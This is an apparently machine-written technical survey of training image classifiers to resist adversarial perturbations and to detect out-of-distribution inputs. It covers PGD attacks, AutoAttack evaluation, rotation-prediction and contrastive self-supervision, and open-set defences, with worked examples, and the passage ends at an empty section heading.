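# Training one model to withstand adversarial inputs and recognise out-of-distribution inputs

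## Adversarial inputs, unfamiliar inputs, and what it means to handle both

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from many labelled pictures and do well on new pictures that resemble them. But an attacker can make a network return the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A network also gives a label from its list to a picture of something that isn't on the list, often with high confidence. Researchers have mostly treated these as separate problems with separate remedies, but a smaller body of work tries to train one model to handle both.

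### A classifier and its two failures

For each of its K classes the network computes a number called a logit, written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Since the probabilities add up to one, no output stands for "none of these", and the closest the network can come is to assign equal probability to every class.

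Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on this set, and it labelled 94.8% of the test photographs correctly. When they attacked it, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 0.0%.

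The other failure, high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, occurs without an attacker. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its top probability averaged 77%. It averaged 72% on photographs of scenes from another dataset. A ten-class model that spread its probability evenly would give 10%. One cause is the exponential in the softmax, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found a deeper cause in networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. These networks compute piecewise linear functions. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays on one linear piece, the gaps between logits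 grow in proportion to distance, and the top probability approaches 100%. Pixel values are bounded, so no photograph can be infinitely far from the training data, but the result shows that confidence can't be relied on to fall with distance.

Inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, or ID. Inputs from outside it are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

### Attacks and adversarial training

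An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network gets wrong even though the perturbation δ is small, meaning that its size stays within a budget ε. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget is 8/255 for each pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The standard way to find such a δ is projected gradient descent, PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

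L is the loss, θ the weights and α the step size. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. With α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 in the original image moves by 2 at each step and stays between 92 and 108. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

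Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as usual. The mathematical justification is Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at the worst δ can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for ReLU networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the support for the method is mainly empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training. PGD's results were also consistent.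 When it was run from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on clean images with normal training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The last three figures are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. The inner attack has to be strong. At this budget, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle only FGSM, and PGD broke them completely. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

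### Why a good result against PGD can mislead

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed on inputs where the tested one failed. With PGD, the bound can be very loose.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the trouble to two sources. One is the fixed step size, which the person running the attack has to guess. The other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

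$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

If p_y is very close to 1, every term in the gradient is so close to 0 that the computer rounds it to 0, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can therefore stop PGD from working and raise the reported robustness, even though it changes no predicted labels and leaves the network as easy to fool as before. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally. Croce and Hein found that nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero in one published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

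Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, halving it whenever progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One of these keeps the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

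where the denominator is the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies top and bottom alike, so the masking trick has no effect. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong classes.) The remaining two attacks work differently: FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack searches at random and needs no gradient.

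Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models. In all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported; the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 models and 30 in 8. One CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% against the ensemble. A model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% against the ensemble.

AutoAttack then became the standard test. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy from any attack. The two can differ because AutoAttack isn't tailored to each defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a stricter requirement, an adaptive attack, which an adversary builds after the defence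 is final, with full knowledge of it and within the stated budget. If a classifier comes with a detector, the adversary must attack the detector as well. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that surviving non-adaptive attacks is necessary but shows very little.

Even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack may fail to expose a weak defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that designing such attacks could not be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) later automated part of the process by searching over building blocks taken from earlier attacks. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8%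 more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence whose gradients looked meaningful to humans, which some take as a sign of robustness, and used only existing techniques to show that it had very little. It also warns that attack code can have bugs. For example, an attack in k stages can drift as far as k times 8/255 from the original image, exceeding the permitted distance without anyone noticing.

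### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector computes a score from the network's output and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the maximum softmax probability. The detector accepts an input only if this probability is above the threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists this score first among the OOD methods it compares.

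A close relative measures how far the whole set of probabilities lies from the uniform distribution U, which gives every class 1/K:

$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p] = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

With three classes, the divergence from uniform is 0.93 for the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.01 for (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). A high value means the network is confident. An anomaly score is high for suspicious inputs, so using the divergence as one requires a minus sign, which is easy to get wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a divergence from uniform and found that its results were close to those of the maximum probability.

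Two measures of a detector's quality are common in the literature, and a small invented example shows how they differ. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives fifteen of twenty in-distribution photographs a top probability of 0.98, and the other five get 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40. Five pictures of house numbers, which belong to no CIFAR-10 class, get 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30.

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input looks more anomalous than a random ID input. With 20 photographs and 5 house numbers, there are 100 pairs to compare. The house number at 0.95 has 15 photographs above it, and the others have 17, 18, 19 and 20. So 89 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 89%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

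FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, a threshold of 0.65 accepts nineteen of the twenty photographs. It also accepts three of the five house numbers, so FPR95 is 60%. The detector looks decent on AUROC but poor on FPR95 because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

Conventions also differ on which class is positive. AUROC does not depend on the choice, but FPR95 does. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of photographs flagged by mistake when 95% of the OOD inputs are caught, and the same scores give 25%.

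Hendrycks and colleagues used the maximum-probability score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The AUROC was 91.9% against house numbers and 87.2% against CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes of everyday things. House numbers are far-OOD because they hardly resemble the training classes. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and, as expected, harder to detect.

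### New classes, new appearances, and two sorts of doubt

"Out of distribution" is a loose phrase, because an input can differ from the training data in more than one way. *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations* (Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to anything drawn from a different distribution, including a photograph taken in fog or with a different camera. Such a change of appearance is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs X changes but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), does not. For example, the correct label for a truck photographed in fog is still "truck". The appearance of a new class is a semantic shift, and none of the existing labels is correct for inputs from that class.

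A classifier should therefore label the foggy truck but decline to label the house number. An adversarial perturbation is like the fog in that it changes an image's appearance, though somebody chose the change for its effect. Noise can belong to either case, because a cat with some noise added is still a cat, while an image of pure noise belongs to no class. Most work on OOD detection is about new classes, so it overlaps heavily with open-set recognition. Salehi and colleagues find that the two fields differ more in their test protocols than in their aims. Open-set studies typically hold back some classes of a dataset, while OOD studies bring in another dataset.

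Uncertainty about a label also has two sources. Data uncertainty comes from classes that overlap. At 32 by 32 pixels, some images could show either a cat or a dog, and more training photographs would not resolve the ambiguity. Knowledge uncertainty comes from an input unlike anything in the training data, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. The softmax output does not separate the two. A blurry pet and a house number could both produce probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, and neither of the simple scores above would distinguish them.

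### Four inputs and two definitions

An input can be familiar or not, and someone may or may not have perturbed it. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (*ACM Computing Surveys*, March 2025), Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) use the resulting four cases to separate two goals that are easy to confuse.

| Input | Example for a CIFAR-10 model | Unified robustness | Robust OOD detection |
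|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ID | a photograph of a cat | accept | accept |
| Perturbed ID | the cat, altered to fool the classifier or the detector | keep the label (attack on the classifier) | accept (attack on the detector) |
| Clean OOD | a house number | reject | reject |
| Perturbed OOD | a house number, altered to pass as familiar | no requirement | reject |

Robust OOD detection concerns only the detector, g, which outputs 1 for "familiar" and 0 for "unfamiliar", and not whether the classifier labels the input correctly. For every perturbation δ within the budget, g(x + δ) must equal 1 if the original x is ID and 0 if it is not. The attacker follows the gradient of the OOD score, whereas an ordinary attacker follows the gradient of the classification loss.

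Unified robustness combines two conditions:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These conditions require the classifier f to keep its prediction unchanged when an ID image is perturbed, and the detector g to be right on clean images, but they never apply g to x + δ. A system could therefore satisfy the formula and still reject every perturbed cat, which would make its robust label useless. It could also accept every perturbed house number as ID. The condition on f has a smaller gap as well. It compares the predictions on the perturbed and clean images but ignores the true label, so a network that answers "cat" to everything passes. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it checks predictions against the true label.

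The survey's wording, unlike its formula, also includes methods that detect and reject both adversarial and OOD inputs, even when the two tasks need different weights or thresholds. In that case "unified" describes the method, and there may be no single system that does both tasks.

### What "single" can mean

Karunanayake and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting one defence instead of two: less computation, easier maintenance, and the old security principle that simple mechanisms are easier to secure. How far those reasons apply depends on what is being combined into one, and papers in this area use "single", "joint" and "unified" for at least four different things.

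- One loss term. The same expression in the training objective helps with both problems, possibly in different networks. Hendrycks and colleagues added the same self-supervised task (a task whose labels come from the images themselves) to an adversarially trained classifier and to an ordinary classifier that served as an OOD detector. They trained the two separately, so the extra task is what the two have in common.
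- One training run. The procedure goes from start to finish once, however many terms its loss contains. Adversarial training with an added term for outlier exposure, which uses unrelated images to teach the network to be unsure, has two terms and one run.
- One trained model. The same weights produce the robust labels and the OOD scores. Getting there may take several runs, for example pre-training followed by fine-tuning. A table that puts robust accuracy next to AUROC supports a claim of this sort only if both numbers come from the same weights.
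- One score at test time. A single number with a single threshold flags perturbed and unfamiliar inputs alike. Many models that count as unified do not offer this, and may not need to: if the label on a perturbed cat is correct, there is no reason to flag the cat.

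## Adding a rotation-prediction task to training

In rotation prediction, one of the simplest self-supervised tasks for images, the training program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network predicts the angle. The program chooses the angle, so nobody has to label it. Hendrycks and colleagues added this task to the training of image classifiers and reported gains in classifying adversarial images and detecting out-of-distribution ones.

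### A shared network with two heads

A classifier's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer, the head, turns the features into one logit per class. Hendrycks and colleagues attached a second head to the same features, with four outputs, one for each rotation angle. Both heads share the earlier layers, so training on rotation prediction also changes the features used for classification.

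The rotation loss averages over the four angles:

$$L_{\text{rot}}(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0^\circ,90^\circ,180^\circ,270^\circ\}} -\log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))$$

Here R_r(x) is the image turned by r, and p_rot is the probability that the second head gives to the correct angle. A head that guesses at random has a loss of log 4, about 1.39. For adversarial training, the full loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x') + 0.5\, L_{\text{rot}}(x'), \qquad x' = \mathrm{PGD}(x)$$

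Setting the weight on the rotation loss to 0 instead of 0.5 gives standard adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the training attack so that PGD maximises the sum of the class loss and the rotation loss, which makes both the class and the angle hard to predict. At test time the attack targets only the class, since nobody relies on the rotation head's prediction.

Learning to predict rotation may help a network withstand attacks because it makes the network learn about shape. They give the example of a zebra, whose stripes may be enough to label it but look much the same upside down. To tell which way up the zebra is, the network needs to find something like its legs and back. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure whether the network relied more on shape afterwards.

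They also ran a control on ordinary, non-adversarial classifiers. Adding rotated photographs to the training set under their usual class labels pushes the network to ignore orientation. On test images corrupted by noise, blur, weather and similar effects, adding these photographs lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 63.7%, while training the network to predict the rotation raised accuracy from 72.3% to 76.9%. So, at least for such corruptions, the gain comes from predicting the rotation rather than from seeing more rotated images.

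### The gain against attacks

The main robustness experiment used CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet 40-2, a network 40 layers deep and twice the standard width. Training used 10 PGD steps and testing used 20, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Standard adversarial training gave 84.2% accuracy on clean images and 44.8% on attacked ones. Adding the rotation task lowered clean accuracy to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy to 50.4%. Attacks with 100 smaller PGD steps gave the same robust accuracies, and the gap between the two networks widened as the perturbation limit at test time increased.

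Rotation prediction helps much less when added to a better defence. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when an attack shifts the network's output away from its output on the clean image. The best combination of TRADES and rotation prediction beat TRADES alone by 1.22 percentage points and standard adversarial training by 7.79. TRADES alone therefore gained about 6.6 points over standard adversarial training, slightly more than rotation prediction alone, and the two gains mostly overlap.

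The reliability of the 5.6-point gain depends on the attacks used to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs and so can get past some kinds of gradient masking. It did no more damage than PGD, which is reassuring. But AutoAttack did not exist yet, and the agreement between 20-step and 100-step PGD cannot rule out a flaw that affects both. AutoAttack might lower robust accuracy for both networks, but the gain would shrink only if the rotation-trained network lost more.

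### Which part of the recipe matters

Some ways of combining the two losses work better than others. Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, compared several on CIFAR-10 with another network, ResNet-18. They used the original photographs for the classification task and a separate copy of each, turned by one random angle, for the rotation task. They varied whether PGD attacked the copies and which losses it was set to increase. The table gives accuracy in percent under 20 steps of PGD, after training at 8/255.

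| Training | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.5 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| Rotation task on clean copies | 86.6 | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Rotation task on attacked copies, attack uses the class loss | 86.2 | 45.8 | 35.5 |
| Rotation task on attacked copies, attack uses both losses | 84.6 | 48.1 | 38.8 |
| Jigsaw task on attacked copies, attack uses both losses | 83.9 | 47.6 | 37.7 |

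Training the rotation task on clean copies improved clean accuracy but gave no robustness at the full budget. Most of the robustness appeared only when the training attack also targeted the rotation task. Using the rotated pictures for both tasks, with no separate copy, reduced robust accuracy to 36.6% and clean accuracy to 74.9%.

This conflicts with an earlier ablation by Hendrycks and colleagues. They retrained their network with an attack on the class loss alone, found that it performed similarly, and concluded that the rotation loss was the crucial component. Hendrycks and colleagues turned each perturbed image to all four angles, while Kucer and colleagues used one angle per copy and a different network. Either difference might explain the conflict. Kucer and colleagues give figures for their comparison, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues only summarise their ablation in words.

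The disagreement bears on why the method works. Kucer and colleagues attribute the gain to a form of ensemble adversarial training, in which the network trains against attacks aimed at two objectives and becomes harder to fool in general. On that account, learning about shape could be secondary. They also tested a jigsaw task, in which a picture is cut into a grid, the pieces are shuffled, and the network has to identify how they were shuffled. It worked nearly as well as rotation, so rotation is not special. But this doesn't settle whether learning about shape matters, because solving a jigsaw also requires some grasp of how the parts of an object fit together.

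Pre-training on a self-supervised task with adversarial inputs gave no further benefit once the rotation task was part of the loss. All of these results come from one dataset and two related networks, with PGD as the only attack.

### Detecting unfamiliar images by their orientation

For OOD detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a different network with the same two heads, using only clean images. The loss they print for it sums the four rotation terms without the factor of 1/4 or the weight of 0.5, so each term counts eight times as much as in the adversarial version.

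The rotation head also helps detect out-of-distribution inputs at test time. The detector rotates the input image to all four angles and measures the head's prediction loss. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to recognise which way up a truck should be, but it hasn't been trained on house numbers, so it should predict their rotation poorly. A high rotation loss is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar input. The detector combines this loss with the divergence of the class probabilities from uniform.

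Mean AUROC across eight sets of OOD images was 91.4% using an ordinary network's maximum softmax probability, and 96.2% with rotation prediction added to training. Results vary greatly between sets, as this selection shows (all figures are percentages, averaged over five runs).

| OOD images | FPR95, baseline | FPR95, rotation | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 25.7 | 2.7 | 91.9 | 98.9 |
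| Textures | 45.4 | 8.9 | 87.9 | 97.4 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 39.5 | 28.7 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 46.0 | 38.4 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 87.2 | 90.9 |

The error rate falls almost to zero on house numbers, but by only one point on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. The gain on CIFAR-100 is probably small because many cues to orientation apply across classes. Sky tends to be at the top of a photograph and ground at the bottom, whatever the object is, so a network can often get the angle right for a class it has never seen. Textures often have no natural way up. AUROC on CIFAR-100 improved by 3.7 points, so the ranking got better overall, but not at the threshold that FPR95 uses.

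The comparison also changes both the training and the score, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the rotation head were removed after training.

### A wrong sign in the printed score

The OOD score, as Hendrycks and colleagues print it, is

$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)] + L_{\text{rot}}(x)$$

The rotation term is high when the network fails to recognise the angle, as an anomaly score should be. The divergence would need a minus sign to work the same way, as noted earlier, but here it has none. Anomalous inputs therefore tend to raise the rotation term and lower the divergence.

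In an invented example, a ten-class network classifies a photograph of a cat, assigning 0.91 to the right class and 0.01 to each of the others, and the rotation head assigns 0.95 to each correct angle. The divergence is 1.85 and the rotation loss is 0.05, so the score is 1.90. For an image of a house number, the network assigns 0.28 to the top class and 0.08 to each of the others, and the rotation head assigns 0.40 to each correct angle. The divergence is 0.10 and the rotation loss is 0.92, so the score is 1.01. The formula as printed therefore wrongly ranks the cat as more out-of-distribution than the house number. Subtracting the divergence instead of adding it gives −1.80 for the cat and 0.82 for the house number, which is the right order.

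The documentation for *GradNormKL*, a detector in the public code library PyTorch-OOD, describes the same pattern. GradNormKL uses the size of the gradient of a divergence from the uniform distribution. Familiar inputs tend to give larger values, so the library negates these values to get an OOD score.

This is probably a notation error, since a divergence with the wrong sign would worsen the results, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 96.2%. The one-class score in the same paper has a similar problem. It sums the probabilities of the correct transformations, which are high for familiar inputs, but is labelled an anomaly score. The paper does include the minus sign for an older rotation-based detector. Anyone reimplementing the method should rederive the signs.

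### Training on a single class

The strongest near-OOD evidence comes from a narrower problem, in which Hendrycks and colleagues trained a detector on one CIFAR-10 class and tested whether it could tell that class from the other nine. They trained the network only to predict rotations and small shifts of the image, and its mean AUROC over the ten classes was 90.1%. A supervised detector trained with a large set of unrelated images (outlier exposure) reached 87.3%, and combining the two methods gave 95.6%. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a version of the rotation detector with more transformations and an attention mechanism scored 85.7%, against 56.1% for the supervised detector.

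The average covers a wide range, from 77.5% for airplanes to 96.9% for automobiles. Tests that split a dataset by class can also be unreliable. *Testing the Test* (2026) describes cases, in what it calls fully unconditional anomaly detection, where normal and held-out classes overlap so much that AUROC falls sharply or the score ranks held-out examples as more normal than normal ones. These results also come from a detector trained without class labels, so a working classifier may not gain as much.

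### Two headline figures from two networks

The robust accuracy of 50.4% and the AUROC of 96.2% come from different networks. The first network was trained on attacked images and the second on clean images, and nothing suggests that the second would withstand an attack. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues prints both figures in one row of a table, so a reader could easily think they describe a single model.

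Results from two networks may not carry over to one, because adversarial training changes how confident a network is, and the OOD score depends on that confidence. The experiments don't establish how well the robust network would detect unfamiliar images. They support only the weakest sense of "single" from the previous section, a shared loss term.

### Putting both aims into one network

In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) built one network for both purposes, with rotation prediction as one of its training tasks. They studied open-set recognition under attack, training on some of a dataset's classes and holding back the rest. At test time the network must label images from the known classes and flag images from the others, and PGD perturbs both kinds.

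The Open-Set Defense Network, OSDN, has an encoder that produces features, followed by three branches: a classifier, a rotation head and a decoder, which tries to redraw the picture from its features. The encoder is a ResNet-18 with a denoising layer after each of its four main blocks. Such a layer replaces the features m at each position i in the image with a weighted average over other positions:

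$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(m_i, m_j)\, m_j$$

The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and N makes the weights add up to one. If an attack disturbs the features at one position, averaging them with the features at similar positions should dilute the disturbance.

Training minimises the unweighted sum of three losses, and the encoder receives attacked images in all of them. The classifier labels the attacked image. The decoder reconstructs the clean version from it, which should remove noise and keep more detail in the features than classification alone requires. The rotation head predicts the angle of a rotated image that PGD has perturbed to make the angle hard to predict.

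The network deals with unknown classes only at test time, using a method called OpenMax, which compares the image's features with the average features of each known class. When the features are far from a class's average, OpenMax reduces that class's logit and adds the amount removed to the logit of an extra "unknown" class. Suppose the logits are 8, 2 and 1, and the image is so far from the top class that OpenMax keeps only a quarter of that class's logit. The known classes' logits become 2, 2 and 1, and the unknown class's logit becomes 6. Since this is the highest of the four, the network rejects the image.

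*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) extends this work with fuller results and an improved network, OSDN-CAML. The new network's denoising layers weight feature channels as well as positions, and it trains alongside a second network that receives only clean images. An added loss pulls the two networks' predictions together. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on known classes, then AUROC for telling known from unknown, both in percent and averaged over three random choices of known classes.

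| Network and test images | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 93.1 / 81.2 | 96.0 / 91.3 | 56.8 / 59.5 |
| Undefended, PGD | 13.0 / 45.6 | 39.3 / 54.1 | 4.4 / 48.6 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 72.5 / 68.8 | 75.8 / 65.3 | 40.4 / 56.6 |
| OSDN, PGD | 74.2 / 70.7 | 78.0 / 71.6 | 41.6 / 58.3 |
| OSDN-CAML, PGD | 76.3 / 74.4 | 81.1 / 74.5 | 43.8 / 59.9 |

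Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the recovery. On CIFAR-10 it raises AUROC under attack from slightly below chance to 68.8%, and OSDN adds about two points to both accuracy and AUROC. The accuracy gain is small compared with the variation between the three splits, which is 4.4 points for OSDN. The AUROC gain is about as large as the variation in AUROC, 1.8 points. The AUROC gain on house numbers is clearer.

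In an ablation on CIFAR-10, adding the rotation task to the network with decoder and denoising layers raised accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% and AUROC from 68.2% to 69.6%, both on attacked images. These gains are much smaller than the two headline gains from Hendrycks and colleagues, but they are better evidence for a joint benefit because accuracy and AUROC were measured on the same trained network.

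The test may make the results look better than they are, because PGD took only five steps and its attack on images from unknown classes was mild. These images have no correct label, so Shao and colleagues had PGD raise the loss on whichever class the network already predicted. That pushes an image away from the known class it most resembles. An attacker who wanted the image accepted would instead push it towards a known class by following the gradient of the detector's score. The AUROC under that attack could be far below the reported 70.7%.

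The 2020 experiments also report OSDN on attacked images only, so they give no figure for rejecting clean unfamiliar images, which unified robustness requires.

The results under FGSM, a single-step attack, are stranger. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes, OSDN-CAML labelled 81.2% of attacked images correctly, while the undefended network labelled 56.8% of clean images correctly. Shao and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this in 2020 and attributed it to the small training set, on which an ordinary network overfits, while attacked images add variety. That may be part of the explanation, but their FGSM used the correct label to compute the perturbation, with a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A network trained on such images could learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself, so the PGD figures are safer to use.

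Scaling up is also difficult. In the 2022 experiments on ImageNet, with 100 known classes and 900 unknown ones, the improved network had 38.4% accuracy under PGD, about five points more than adversarial training. Its AUROC was 57.0%, compared with 54.1% for adversarial training and 50% for guessing.

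## Contrastive learning and adversarial pre-training

Contrastive learning is another common self-supervised task, but it compares images, whereas rotation prediction uses one at a time. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. Researchers in both adversarial robustness and OOD detection adopted it around 2020, but the two groups used it in nearly opposite ways.

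### The loss on one image

Take a photograph of a cat in a batch that also contains a truck and a frog. The training program makes two altered copies of the cat, perhaps a close crop and a mirror image with shifted colours. An encoder turns each copy into features, and a small extra network called the projector turns the features into a vector z. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The loss for the first copy is

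$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z^{+})/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z^{+})/\tau} + \sum_{k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

where z⁺ is the vector of the other cat copy, known as the positive, and the z_k are the vectors of the other images, known as negatives. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the other copy in place of the correct class.

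Suppose τ is 0.5 and the first copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the second copy, 0.3 to the truck and 0.1 to the frog. The fraction is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. Training lowers the loss by drawing the two cat copies together and pushing the truck and frog away.

Without class labels, contrastive learning cannot identify which images belong to the same class. When it compares a cat image with the rest of the batch, it treats an image of another cat as a negative, just as it does an image of a truck.

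Most of this work builds on SimCLR, which uses this loss with random crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey. To get a classifier, one discards the projector and trains a single linear layer on the encoder's features, using labels. This is called linear probing if the encoder stays frozen and fine-tuning if its weights are also updated.

### Attacking one of the copies

Ordinary contrastive learning gives almost no protection against attacks. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. The model correctly labelled 91.3% of clean images but only 0.6% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255.

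Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), runs PGD on one copy of each image to increase the contrastive loss. The attack needs no class label, because its aim is to make the network mistake the image for a different image. For the cat, the perturbation might lower the similarity to the other copy from 0.8 to 0.3 and raise the similarity to the truck from 0.3 to 0.8. The loss then rises from 0.48 to 1.48. Training uses the perturbed copy as an additional positive:

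$$L = L_{\text{con}}\big(t(x),\, \{t'(x),\, t(x)^{\text{adv}}\}\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)^{\text{adv}},\, \{t'(x)\}\big)$$

Here t(x) and t′(x) are the two copies, the positives are in braces, and the other images in the batch are the negatives in both terms. When there are two positives, the numerator of the loss is the sum of their exponentials. The second term pulls the perturbed copy towards the clean one.

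The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, linear layer | 91.3 | 0.6 |
| RoCL, linear layer trained on clean images | 83.7 | 40.3 |
| RoCL, linear layer trained on attacked images | 80.4 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial training with labels | 81.6 | 44.5 |
| TRADES | 77.0 | 48.0 |

An encoder trained without labels therefore came close to the supervised defences. RoCL also withstood some types of attack it had not trained on better than supervised adversarial training did. When attacks were limited by the total change across all pixels instead of the change to each pixel, RoCL kept 76.2% accuracy at the larger of two limits, compared with 55.7% for supervised adversarial training.

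The network's robustness depends heavily on the loss used for the training attack. An attack that only lowered the cosine similarity between the two copies of an image produced a network with 9.3% robust accuracy. An attack that raised the squared distance between their vectors gave 40.1%, almost the same as the full contrastive loss. The squared-distance attack uses no negatives, so they may not be essential to the attack.

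Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), also from 2020, is similar but uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. These layers rescale features using batch averages.

### Splitting the work into two stages

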